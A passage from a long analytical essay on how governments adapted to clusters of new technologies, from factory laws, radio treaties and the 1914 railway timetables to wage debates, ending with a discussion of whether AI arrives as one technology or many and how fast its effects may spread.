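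Pensions, warships and tariff disputes did far more to bring about these taxes than the supervision of new industries, which cost little by comparison. The income tax mattered more later, because a government that already had forms, collectors and legal authority could raise a lot of money quickly. The top American rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918.

### Counting what machines did to work

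Massachusetts opened the first American office for labour statistics in 1869. Congress set up a federal bureau in 1884 under Carroll Wright, who had run the Massachusetts office, and France, Germany and Britain created similar bodies in the early 1890s. These offices collected figures on wages, hours, strikes and accidents. Legislators had previously relied mostly on anecdotes about these subjects.

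In 1894 Congress asked Wright to find out how machinery affected workers and the cost of production. Congress wanted this done quickly because the men who remembered the older methods were "fast passing away". Over the next five years, his staff found pairs of producers who made the same thing, one by hand and the other by machine, and recorded each task, who did it, what tool they used and how long it took (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019, *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*). The 1899 report covered 672 pairs.

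One comparison covered the production of a hundred pairs of men's laced shoes. The hand shoemaker performed 72 tasks, including carving a wooden form for each customer's feet. The factory needed 173 tasks, 80 of them driven by steam, and bought its wooden forms ready-made in standard sizes.

Wright admitted that he could not add up the results. His staff had collected more detail than anyone could summarise by hand, so Congress received two enormous volumes but no general answer to its question. More than a century later, Atack and colleagues analysed the figures by computer and found that machine methods cut the time needed to make a product to about one-seventh on average.

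Only about 4 per cent of hand tasks had no counterpart in the factory, while a third of factory tasks were new. About a fifth of the new tasks were supervising workers or inspecting and packing the goods, and another 15 per cent or so were done by the people who ran the steam engines. Factories also divided the tasks much more finely among workers. The median hand worker did two of the listed tasks, and the median factory worker did one.

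Steam power only partly explains the gain in factory productivity. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) estimate in *Mechanization Takes Command?* that factories had mechanised about half of their operations and that powered machinery accounted for only a quarter to a third of the gain. Finer division of labour probably explains much of the rest.

The data have limits. Wright's agents did not choose the products at random, and they recorded labour time and pay but not prices or profits. In thirteen cases they could no longer find a suitable American hand producer and used a foreign one. They also measured steam-powered factories just as electric motors were beginning to replace steam. Even so, the study was an impressive attempt by a government to measure a technological change as it happened. Its weak point was analysis, and hiring more agents to collect data would not have fixed that.

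### Did engineers or new industries put the United States ahead?

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and by 1913 the average American was richer than the average Briton. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this change to ask which institutions help a country benefit from new technology.

The usual answer in his field, the leading-sector account, is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, where its firms earn monopoly profits until others catch up. On that view, a government should back the research and companies most likely to win those industries.

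Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that a general-purpose technology benefits an economy mainly by spreading slowly through all of it, and that the country that gains most is the one with enough people who can adapt the technology to ordinary uses, even if the first inventions came from elsewhere. For this period, he focuses on interchangeable manufacture, in which machines make parts similar enough to be swapped for one another, and on the large supply of American mechanical engineers with ordinary, practical skills.

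The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land to fund colleges of agriculture and "the mechanic arts". The number of American engineers rose from roughly 7,000 in 1880 to 136,000 in 1920, according to census counts. British engineers mostly learned through apprenticeship, which could produce excellent craftsmen but gave fewer people formal training.

Germany is the best test of the two accounts. Its chemists led the world, and its firms made more than four-fifths of all synthetic dyes in 1913, yet German output per worker stayed well below the American level. This favours Ding's account. The American case alone does little to distinguish the two, because the United States both had plenty of engineers and led in several new industries, such as cars and electrical equipment.

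Other factors could explain much of the American lead without either theory. The economic historian Gavin Wright showed in 1990 that American manufactured exports depended heavily on the country's cheap minerals. Stephen Broadberry found in 1998 that American manufacturing workers were already about twice as productive as British ones in the nineteenth century. The United States caught up with Britain overall largely because people left farming and because services such as transport and shops became more efficient. Engineers could still have contributed, since they also worked on railways and in power companies, but factories are a less obvious place to look for the cause. It is also likely both that engineers helped industries grow and that growing industries drew people into engineering.

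Ding relies on three historical cases, which are too few to hold natural resources, market size and wages constant. His argument is most persuasive as a warning against judging a country by its inventions alone.

### Which came first: industry, votes or officials?

Germany, Britain, the United States, Japan and Russia faced many of the same technologies with very different governments. These countries had developed modern industry, voting rights and professional administration in different orders.

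| | Large-scale industry | Voting for a national parliament | Professional civil service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | From the late 18th century | About 60 per cent of men by 1884, all men in 1918 | Open examinations from 1870 |
| Germany | From the 1850s | All men over 25 from 1871 | Examinations in Prussia from the 18th century |
| United States | From the mid-19th century | Most white men by 1840 | Examinations for some posts from 1883 |
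| Japan | From the 1880s | About 1 per cent of the population in 1890, all men over 25 in 1925 | Examinations from 1887 |
| Russia | Mainly from the 1890s | From 1906, with very unequal votes | A system of ranks from 1722, but patronage remained common |

The political scientist Martin Shefter argued in the 1970s that where a country had professional officials before mass parties formed, those officials could stop politicians from handing out government jobs. Where parties came first, they treated the jobs as rewards and fought to keep them. Germany and the United States fit this pattern well. Germany already had trained administrators when it introduced accident insurance in 1884, while American reformers first had to take control of government jobs away from the parties.

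A government could have a strong administration without being accountable to the people it governed. German men could vote for the national parliament, but the emperor chose the chancellor, and Prussia weighted votes in its own elections by how much tax each voter paid. Bismarck introduced social insurance partly to draw workers away from the socialist party, which he had restricted by law, and he opposed stricter limits on working hours. Japan's officials built model factories and telegraph lines in the 1870s, but its parliament did not pass a general factory law until 1911, and employers won a five-year delay before it took effect.

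From 1882, Russia's government appointed factory inspectors, who also had to keep order in the factories. It legalized unions only in 1906, after strikes and mutinies had nearly brought it down. Japan and Russia both had officials long before they had many voters, but their histories after 1905 were very different, so the order in which officials and voters appeared cannot explain much by itself. War, land ownership and Russia's size also mattered.

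Shefter's contrast can also make the American government seem weaker than it was. In *Legal Origins of the Modern American State*, Novak disputes the common view that American law mainly held the state back. He thinks historians have paid too much attention to a few famous cases such as *Lochner* and too little to the many ordinary statutes, rulings and administrative decisions through which lawyers and judges gave the government new powers. He is right that most regulation survived, but his argument does less to explain why it often came later than in Britain or Germany.

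### Unions for telegraphs and radio

Some technologies were of limited use unless governments worked together. Before the 1860s, a telegraph clerk at many European borders had to write out each message and hand it to a clerk from the next country, who sent it on. In 1865 twenty states met in Paris and founded the International Telegraph Union. They agreed on common equipment and a common way of setting prices, and three years later they created a permanent office in Berne. The members extended their rules to the telephone in 1885, so the telephone did not need a separate organisation.

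Radio was harder because one company had a commercial reason to resist. Guglielmo Marconi's company leased ships both radio sets and operators, and the operators refused to exchange ordinary messages with anyone using a competitor's equipment. In 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia was sailing home from the United States on a ship with German equipment and could not get a message of thanks through to President Theodore Roosevelt. Germany called a conference the following year.

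In Berlin in 1906, nearly thirty governments agreed that coastal stations and ships must accept each other's radio messages, whatever equipment they used. Britain and Italy, which had close ties to Marconi, resisted the rule. The United States Senate approved the treaty only in 1912, shortly before the *Titanic* sank. A ship much closer than the one that rescued the survivors missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. Later that year, a conference in London tightened the rules on keeping radio watch, and governments signed a treaty on safety at sea in 1914.

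Governments agreed on the first general treaty on radio about six years after Marconi's commercial service for ships began, which was fast compared with most national laws of the period. Every country gained from a wider network and lost by staying out. Specialists could also settle most of the details without competing for time with disputes over tariffs or colonies.

### Limiting several weapons at once

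The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 had a much more ambitious agenda. Tsar Nicholas II invited governments to discuss limits on armaments, partly because Russia could not easily afford to match Austria-Hungary's new quick-firing guns. The Russian proposals included a freeze on military budgets and bans on new rifles, stronger explosives, submarines, and bombs dropped from balloons. Delegates from 26 countries met for ten weeks.

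The governments agreed to three narrow bans. The first prohibited dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. The other two prohibited shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas and bullets that expanded inside the body. They rejected the freeze on budgets and the limits on rifles, explosives and submarines.

The proposals failed when a government expected the weapon to be useful, not because the delegates tried to control too many technologies at once. The delegates divided the work between committees of military and naval experts, who had time to discuss each weapon. Most delegates could easily give up gas shells and aerial bombing, because neither yet had much military value. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, refused even the ban on gas. He argued that nobody had developed such a shell and that gas might be no crueller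 than drowning sailors with a torpedo.

When German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915 and let the wind carry it, German officials could argue that the narrowly worded declaration covered only shells. The ban on bombing from the air expired in 1904. Several of the main military powers, including Germany and France, did not sign its renewal in 1907, by which time airships looked more promising.

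The delegates also wrote some technology-neutral rules. They prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and a clause proposed by the Russian lawyer Fyodor Martens protected civilians and soldiers under general principles where no specific rule applied. Those rules could cover weapons nobody had thought of in 1899, but they were so general that each army could interpret them in its own favour.

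### Did railways and telegraphs hurry Europe into war?

A Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands, and on 28 July it declared war by telegram. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop, declared war on 1 August and attacked Belgium three days later.

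In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the railways for the outbreak of war in 1914. Germany's generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to beat France first, while Russia, with its long distances and fewer railways, was still assembling its army. So each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not would make the plan less likely to work. German mobilisation took about 11,000 trains, on a schedule that officers had spent years preparing. The plan also sent the first troops into neutral Luxembourg and Belgium almost at once. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II hoped Britain would stay neutral if he attacked only Russia, but his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise a new deployment for so many men.

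Stephen Kern made a similar case about the telegraph in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983). Diplomats used to waiting days for a reply now received dozens of telegrams a day. Messages crossed, arrived out of order or took hours to decode, and ministers answered proposals that events had already made obsolete. The telegraph and the railway made each other's effects worse, because news of a mobilisation arrived at once and the speed of the trains made it urgent.

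There is good reason to doubt that speed was decisive. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to send its demands, partly so that the French president would have left Russia and could not easily consult his ally in person. Its ministers chose the 48-hour limit themselves and wrote terms they expected Serbia to refuse. European governments had also used telegraphs and military railways for decades without a general war. During the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, Austria-Hungary and Russia kept extra troops under arms for months and then stood them down.

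Historians also dispute how far the generals' timetables constrained the politicians. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the German army's railway section, wrote after the war that his staff could have turned most of the army east, though he had his department's reputation to defend. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that political leaders understood that mobilisation would probably mean war and went ahead anyway. Fritz Fischer had argued earlier that German leaders were willing to risk a general war, or even wanted one. Few historians now accept all of Fischer's case, but most agree that the politicians made real choices in July 1914.

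David Stevenson's 1999 account, in which railways had a slower effect, is more convincing. Russia was using French loans to build new lines towards its western border, and German generals expected that by about 1917 the Russian army would mobilise too quickly for their war plan to work. They therefore had a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war a few years later, however much time the diplomats had that summer.

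## Was the strain caused by the number of technologies, their speed, or something else?

Most of the longer delays before the war had political causes, with people who stood to lose money or influence from a new rule able to hold it up. The number of technologies seems to have made things worse in a few overworked offices. There is little sign that speed did much to lengthen delays. The case for speed looks stronger in July 1914 than almost anywhere else in the period, but even then ministers set the deadlines themselves. This ranking rests mainly on case histories, because nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

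### Speed

American households adopted the car much faster than the telephone, yet an authority with power over cars appeared seven years after they went on sale, compared with 32 years for the telephone. This counts against speed as the main problem, because lawmakers should then have had more trouble with the car. However, licensing drivers is also much easier than controlling telephone charges.

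The result is less clear for injuries. American road deaths rose from about 4,000 in 1913 to more than 30,000 in 1930. Deaths per car fell by more than half, so the increase came from growth in the number of cars. Rapid adoption may therefore have increased the harm without lengthening the delay.

White phosphorus matches count more plainly against speed, because governments took decades to ban them even though the industry changed slowly.

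### Number

If the main problem was that the technologies arrived at the same time, unrelated bills should have delayed each other. But Congress finished three difficult bills in one session in 1906. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Hepburn Act on railway rates on 29 June, and the Pure Food and Drug Act and a meat inspection law the next day. This undercuts the prediction, although reformers had been bringing food bills to Congress since about 1880, and other business could have delayed the earlier ones.

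The lags compared earlier also fit poorly with the idea that the strain came from many technologies arriving at once, because lags were shorter when more technologies were arriving. For the two technologies that went on sale before 1870, steamboats and railways, the median lag was 28 years in Britain and about 60 in the United States. For the four that went on sale between 1870 and 1914, it was two and a half years in Britain and 26 in the United States. Two technologies are very few to compare against, though, and the later lags may have been shorter because lawmakers had learned from the railways.

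Evidence from courts and agencies gives more support to the idea that the number of technologies caused the strain. The Supreme Court's backlog shows that a shared bottleneck can delay cases for years, but the backlog had doubled before the telephone existed. The Interstate Commerce Commission is a better example, because it did very little about telephones while it was busy with railways, although it also had less to do because state commissions handled most telephone charges.

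### Interaction

Electric trams caused noise on telephone lines, and British officials applied a law written for steam engines to the first motor cars. Technologies could clearly create problems for one another or make an old rule unsuitable, but it is less clear that this caused long delays. New York's highest court ruled on the tram interference in 1892, four years after the first large electric tramway opened in Virginia. It held that streets exist mainly for travel, so the telephone company had to protect its own lines.

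The existing evidence doesn't show whether the number of technologies, their speed, or something else caused the strain. One quick ruling isn't enough to tell, and nobody seems to have compared disputes involving two technologies with similar disputes involving one.

### Unequal power

The argument from power predicts that reformers will often have a workable remedy long before they have the votes. This happened repeatedly. Minnesota's labour bureau recommended paying injured workers regardless of fault 21 years before the state adopted the policy, and a congressman proposed regional appeals courts 15 years before Congress created them.

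The evidence is weaker for the prediction that large firms will get their way. Railway companies fought the Hepburn bill and lost. Both unions and employers opposed workers' compensation for years. The evidence better supports a broad version of the argument, in which fights over who will pay delay reforms, than a narrow one in which rich companies buy officials.

The broad version is also harder to disprove, since almost every delayed bill had an opponent. A fair test would have to identify the likely opponents in advance and predict how long they could delay a bill.

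### Britain's first factories

Britain's early industrial revolution brought fewer technologies that needed new rules, mainly textile machinery and the steam engine. If the number of technologies caused the later delays, protection should have come quickly in this earlier period.

Factory regulation came very slowly. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. In 1802 Parliament passed an Act to protect apprentices in mills, but left enforcement to local magistrates and the visitors they appointed. Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, writes that these visitors rarely sent in reports and that mill owners increasingly failed to register their mills.

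The first law with paid inspectors came 62 years after Arkwright's mill, in 1833. It barred children under nine from textile factories and limited those aged nine to thirteen to 48 hours a week. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* records that four inspectors had to cover about 4,000 mills, so many owners evaded the law. Parliament did not require owners to fence dangerous machinery until 1844.

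In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) blame unequal power for workers' poor treatment. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. The 1833 law came a year after the Reform Act widened the vote, which fits their argument, but most of the new voters were middle class. Campaigners against slavery and some mill owners also supported factory reform. Few children under nine still worked in the mills by then, so the law's ban on employing them cost owners little.

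In the cotton industry, workers' fortunes seem to have depended less on how fast the machines improved than on whether there was other work. A worker using the new spinning machines needed 2,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton in 1780 and 300 hours by about 1795. Workers rioted against the machines in 1779, but cheap yarn created so much work in weaving that many former spinners found new jobs. Power looms improved at a broadly similar rate in the early nineteenth century, but handloom weavers had no comparable work to move into, and their real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

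Power looms probably do not explain the whole fall in handloom weavers' earnings. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 on handlooms. The number of handloom weavers had risen by almost a third since 1806, and the added competition for work must have pushed earnings down too.

### Did wages stagnate?

The economist Robert Allen found that British output per worker grew much faster than real wages in the early nineteenth century. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich from their workers' misery. In a popular version of the estimate, output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while wages rose 12 per cent.

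*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) used newer figures for national output and found a much smaller gap between productivity and wages. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9 per cent and real earnings by 11.6 per cent. The gap widened after 1820 and had narrowed again by 1850. On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly.

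Crafts also disputes Allen's finding that workers received a shrinking share of national income. The disagreement is partly about prices. The price of what workers buy matters for their living standards, while the price of what they produce matters for their share of income. Suppose wages and the price of bread both rise by 10 per cent while the price of cloth falls by 20 per cent. A mill worker who spends everything on bread is no better off, but the mill owner has to sell 37.5 per cent more cloth to pay that worker (1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375).

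Allen had to use the cost of living for both purposes. Crafts instead uses a price index for national output and estimates that labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4 per cent. The share going to profits also rose, but at the expense of landlords.

Population growth also held wages down. Crafts calculates that population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so a small rise was a good result.

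Estimates of wages still differ, so average wages are a poor guide to whether British institutions were failing. *Unreal wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, estimates that real earnings rose 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840. It uses the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. The handloom weavers are better evidence than average wages, because their losses were large and Parliament did little to help them.

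### The decades after 1914

Congress regulated aviation in 1926 and radio in 1927, even though more technologies were in everyday use then than in the 1890s. This suggests that the number of technologies did not cause the strain. The radio law came within a year of a court ruling that the government could not control which frequencies stations used. Stations were interfering with each other's signals, and broadcasters wanted the government to restore order.

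Congress had much less success with child labour. The Supreme Court struck down federal laws in 1918 and 1922, and too few states ratified a constitutional amendment that Congress proposed in 1924. A lasting federal law came only in 1938. Child labour was an older problem than radio, but regulating it met determined opposition, while the radio industry wanted to be regulated. This contrast is evidence that political power and hostile courts caused the strain, and evidence against the explanation that too many technologies arrived at once.

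Between 1933 and 1938 Congress created new bodies to supervise share trading, communications, labour relations and civil aviation, and introduced old-age pensions and a national minimum wage. A quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the president's party had very large majorities. Legislators in calmer times could probably have done more at once than they did, though the speed at which these laws passed does not show how well officials could enforce them.

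Comparisons between the periods before and after 1914 have a serious weakness, because war and depression changed so much else. *One world of labour regulation, two worlds of trade* (Huberman, 2013) compares labour laws in Belgium before the war with similar ones in Brazil in the 1920s. In both countries the laws led firms to invest in new equipment. Belgian firms became better exporters, but Brazil did not gain in the same way because world trade was collapsing.

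### Countries that industrialised late

Countries that industrialised late met more technologies at once. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that late industrialisers also built different institutions. They could copy existing machines but lacked capital, so some organisation had to collect it and direct it to industry. Large banks did this in Germany, and the government did it in Russia. Albert Hirschman later pointed out that Latin American industry had often begun with small private makers of consumer goods, without such help.

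Gerschenkron was explaining industrial growth rather than worker protection, but dates that Huberman and Meissner collected allow a rough test. By 1914, nine of their 22 countries had adopted all five labour laws described earlier, from factory inspection to accident compensation.

| Country | First of the five laws | Last of the five | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1833 | 1901 | 68 |
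| Switzerland | 1833 | 1911 | 78 |
| Germany | 1853 | 1891 | 38 |
| France | 1871 | 1898 | 27 |
| Australia | 1873 | 1914 | 41 |
| Austria | 1883 | 1895 | 12 |
| United States | 1889 | 1913 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 1889 | 1901 | 12 |
| Bulgaria | 1905 | 1913 | 8 |

Countries that started later generally finished faster, although they were dealing with textile mills, railways and electricity in the same few decades. They could copy laws as well as machines from countries that had started earlier. The table exaggerates the pattern because a country that started in 1905 could appear in it only if it finished within nine years. The other 13 countries, including Italy, Russia and Spain, had not adopted all five by 1914.

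Japan is a closer test, because its government dealt with several technologies in the same years. It ran the telephone service from its opening in 1890, and in 1896 it issued national rules for electricity suppliers, about nine years after Tokyo's first power station opened. But a factory law took effect only in 1916, 33 years after the first large cotton mill opened, and its ban on night work for women only in 1929. Japanese officials could respond quickly to new machines, but they were much slower when the mill owners would have to pay and the workers, most of them young women, had no vote.

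*Compressed Development* (Whittaker, Zhu and colleagues, 2008) extends Gerschenkron's idea to the present, arguing that countries such as China now go through several stages of development at once. Chinese doctors treat tuberculosis, a disease of poverty, while obesity spreads among the middle class. The government was still trying to get every rural child through nine years of school while the share of young people in higher education rose from 4 per cent in 1990 to 21 per cent in 2005. The paper uses the term "policy stretch" for what happens when a state has to meet such different demands with limited resources.

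Policy stretch is close to simultaneity, but the study does not measure whether it causes delays. The effects of number and speed are also hard to separate. Chery, a Chinese carmaker, built its first prototype in December 1999 and was producing cars in volume fifteen months later, so regulators faced faster firms as well as more kinds of problem.

The study is most useful on how China coped. Some local governments supported the carmaker Geely against national policy, which favoured joint ventures with foreign firms. When Geely succeeded, the national government changed its policy. In the waiting-line model, local governments acted as extra servers and could try things before the national government had time to consider them. Whittaker and colleagues do not present China as an example to follow, and they note that local officials could also use this freedom badly.

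### What else changed in the same years?

Between 1870 and 1910, Chicago's population grew from about 300,000 to 2.2 million. The city would have needed new rules on housing, milk and sewage even without the telephone. City growth is a *confounder*, a separate influence whose effects can be mistaken for those of another cause. There were several others, and most of them could have either increased or eased the strain.

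| Confounder | How it could slow a response | How it could speed one up |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Employers fear competitors in countries without the rule | Trading partners demand similar rules |
| Migration | New arrivals often cannot vote | People can leave a declining area |
| City growth | Councils have more to pay for at once | People with the same complaint live close together |
| Wider voting rights | New voters bring more demands | Politicians need workers' votes |
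| Federalism | Each state waits for its competitors to act | One state tries a rule and others copy it |
| Hostile courts | Judges strike down new laws | Rulings show legislators what will survive |
| Concentrated wealth | Owners can pay for lawyers and lobbying | Large firms attract public anger and are easy to inspect |

Trade and migration had measurable effects. Huberman and Lewchuk (2002) built an index of labour rules and social insurance in 17 European countries, and found that protection varied with how open each country was to trade. Bräuer and Kersting, in *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation*, studied the arrival of cheap American grain in Prussia. Employment and total income fell in the affected areas, but income per person did not, and politics did not become more polarised. They attribute this to many people moving away. If they are right, Prussia's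 calm politics is not evidence that its institutions handled the shock well.

Federalism weakened trade pressure in the United States. Huberman and Meissner point out that the national government negotiated access to foreign markets, while the states passed most labour laws. A foreign government could not easily offer Ohio lower tariffs in exchange for shorter working hours.

Researchers cannot simply adjust for all of these influences, because the new technologies caused some of them. Electric trams and steel-framed buildings, for example, helped cities grow, so comparing only cities with equal growth would remove part of the technologies' effect.

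### Have societies become faster at adapting?

Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, thinks people worry too much about institutions falling behind. He argues in *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?* that change has accelerated but societies' ability to adapt has improved even more. Scientists now detect problems earlier, as they did with damage to the ozone layer, and people can respond faster because they have better communications, transport and manufacturing.

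Crawford's most relevant example compares two poisons that destroyed workers' jaws. White phosphorus matches appeared in 1830, and the United States acted against them in 1912. Makers of luminous dials began to use radium paint around 1914 and stopped by about 1960 or 1970. By his count, the gap was more than 80 years for phosphorus and at most 56 for radium.

The contrast is stronger if we count from when doctors recognised each disease. Phosphorus was banned internationally about sixty years after that point. American doctors linked radium paint to disease in the mid-1920s, and the federal government published a safety limit in 1941.

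Two other poisons are counterexamples. British factory inspectors reported on asbestos disease in 1930, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. American health officials debated the dangers of leaded petrol in 1925, and the United States fully banned it for road vehicles only in 1996. Radium paint was a small industry, while asbestos and leaded petrol were large ones, so the date may matter less than who would lose from a ban.

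Crawford's other examples are uneven. He asks whether any developed country has recently lost as many people as Ireland did after the potato blight of the 1840s. Wealth and accountable government probably do more than experience with change to explain why developed countries have avoided such losses. Developed countries are by definition rich, while Ireland was poor, and a famine in Bengal killed at least two million people as late as 1943.

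He also compares the printing press, which contributed to more than a century of religious wars, with the internet, which has done less damage in its first thirty years. But thirty years after Gutenberg began printing, Luther had not yet been born, and an observer at that time would have thought the press was safe too.

The comparison between the 1918 influenza and Covid-19 is much better. In 1918 doctors did not know that a virus caused influenza. In 2020 scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and several countries had begun vaccinating people by the end of the year. This is good evidence that medical detection and response have become faster, but weaker evidence about institutions, since countries with the same vaccines had very different death rates.

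Crawford admits that he thought of his examples quickly and may have picked those that suited him. The shrinking lags for steamboats, electricity and later technologies give him some independent support, though they cover only technologies that governments eventually regulated. There is also evidence that economies have learned to use inventions sooner. Crafts found long delays before steam and electricity raised productivity, whereas Kishtainy calls the speed of the gains from computing unprecedented. But learning to profit from a technology is easier than learning to limit its harm, because the people who find profitable uses usually get the reward.

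*Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, a later book chapter by Crawford, argues that people have tried only a tiny fraction of all possible laws and institutions, so there must be better ones still to find. That is probably true, but a good idea can take a long time to win enough votes, as workers' compensation did in Minnesota.

### How a cluster could help

Several technologies arriving together could also make reform easier, because people with different complaints may support the same remedy. A farmer who paid too much for freight and a shopkeeper who paid too much for gas could both vote for a candidate who promised a strong public commission. Companies could also organize together. The National Association of Manufacturers, founded in 1895 mainly to promote trade, began a campaign against unions in 1903.

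Governments could also reuse institutions. Britain's Parliament wrote its early factory laws for textile mills. UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes how an Act of 1867 extended them to any factory with at least 50 workers and to several named industries, including ironworks and printing. According to Innes, even the weak Act of 1802 had helped, because it established that factory conditions were Parliament's business, so later reformers only had to argue about how much Parliament should regulate them.

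Suppose it takes five years to design the first commission and one year to adapt it to each further industry. Six industries then need ten years of work instead of thirty. But legislators must finish the first commission before anyone can copy it. If all six industries need rules at once, either five must wait or legislators must design several commissions from scratch. Reuse therefore works best when technologies arrive some years apart, as railways and electricity did. That spacing is less favorable to a coalition, which works best when people have their complaints at the same time.

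Reuse can also cause overload. The 1867 Act put so many more workplaces under inspection that officials had trouble enforcing it.

### A better test

We cannot separate the effect of clustering from the effects of other conditions by studying only one historical cluster. Suppose a calm period had two new technologies and an average delay of ten years, and a crowded period had six technologies and an average delay of twenty. The extra ten years might come from the four extra technologies, at two and a half years each, or equally from more hostile courts, or from any mixture of the two. Comparing Britain, Germany and the United States helps only a little, because the main technologies reached all three at about the same time.

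Towns would give researchers far more to compare. Between 1880 and 1920, some American towns got electric trams and a telephone exchange within a year or two, while others got them ten years apart. Researchers could find the dates in trade directories and newspapers. They could then use council minutes to measure how long each town took to deal with a problem unrelated to either technology, such as dirty milk. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

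| Towns | Average time from first petition to a milk rule |
|---|---|
| No trams or telephones yet | 24 months |
| Trams and telephones, ten years apart | 30 months |
| Trams and telephones, within two years | 40 months |

Here, having both technologies adds six months, and getting them close together adds another ten, which would be the effect of simultaneity. That effect should be largest in towns where one committee handled everything and smallest where separate boards dealt with streets and health. To test speed as well, researchers could record how fast the number of telephones grew in each town.

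Rich towns probably attracted several technologies at once, and they may also have had more capable councils. Researchers would therefore need something that affected when technologies arrived but had little to do with how well a town was governed. The Swedish study of strikes used distance from hydroelectric plants to predict when places would get electricity. A study of two technologies would need a second predictor, perhaps distance from the route of a long-distance telephone line. The comparison would also require that towns that later got both technologies together had been no slower than others beforehand.

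The number of towns needed in each group is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If delays typically vary by 24 months around the average, detecting a ten-month difference takes about 90 towns in each group, and a five-month difference about 360. Samples of these sizes give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 1900 census counted roughly 900 American towns with at least 5,000 people, so a comparison should be able to detect a large effect but might miss a small one. Using distance to predict when each technology arrived would require even more towns.

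Towns also copied one another's rules, and states sometimes imposed them, so researchers would have to leave out state-imposed milk rules. A council is much smaller than Congress, so the result might not apply to national government. Researchers could at least use the minutes to count the items each council considered and check whether towns with several new technologies had fuller agendas.

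## Is AI one technology or many arriving at once?

A town council in 1900 could easily tell a tram from a telephone, but it is harder to say whether AI is one technology or many. A hospital that summarises patients' notes with AI, a bank that answers customers with it and a pupil who writes essays with it may all be using the same model. Yet these uses raise separate questions for a medical regulator, a banking regulator and a school. Whether shocks count as simultaneous depends on how many responses are needed in the same years, so a single technology could in principle produce simultaneous shocks.

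### The speed of organisations

The best-known case for treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people will stay in control of AI and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not mean minor.

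Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms start using the products, and then change their working habits, organisation and rules. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model might help a software company build a tool for hospitals within weeks, but the hospital still has to buy it, train its nurses and settle who is liable for a mistake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

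They expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so a laboratory breakthrough does not count against their view. This makes the view hard to refute in the short run. Rapid change in employment or output would be much better evidence against it.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since set two limits on the argument, one of which concerns misuse. In May 2026 they pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. A criminal can use a new model the day it appears, while the bank he attacks may need a year to approve its own defences. On their account, some harms could therefore spread much faster than the benefits.

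The other limit concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. In 2025 they thought it mattered little, because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the laboratory. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This is a concession because it leaves open the case that worries their critics most.

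### A century of inventions in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring many other technologies with it. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade.

The argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available to run models has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these two trends would allow AI research effort to grow 25-fold a year. The table applies the human and AI growth rates to the years around the one in which the two efforts are equal, and sets human effort in that year at 1.

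| | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One year after | 1.04 | 25.00 | 26.04 |

On these figures, AI would do 4 per cent of research one year and 96 per cent two years later. A legislature that waited for clear signs of change would have very little time to act.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers solve the easier problems first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both and calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They raise this to 10,000 times because experiments also need equipment and time. Even in their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade, which they conclude is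 far more than enough.

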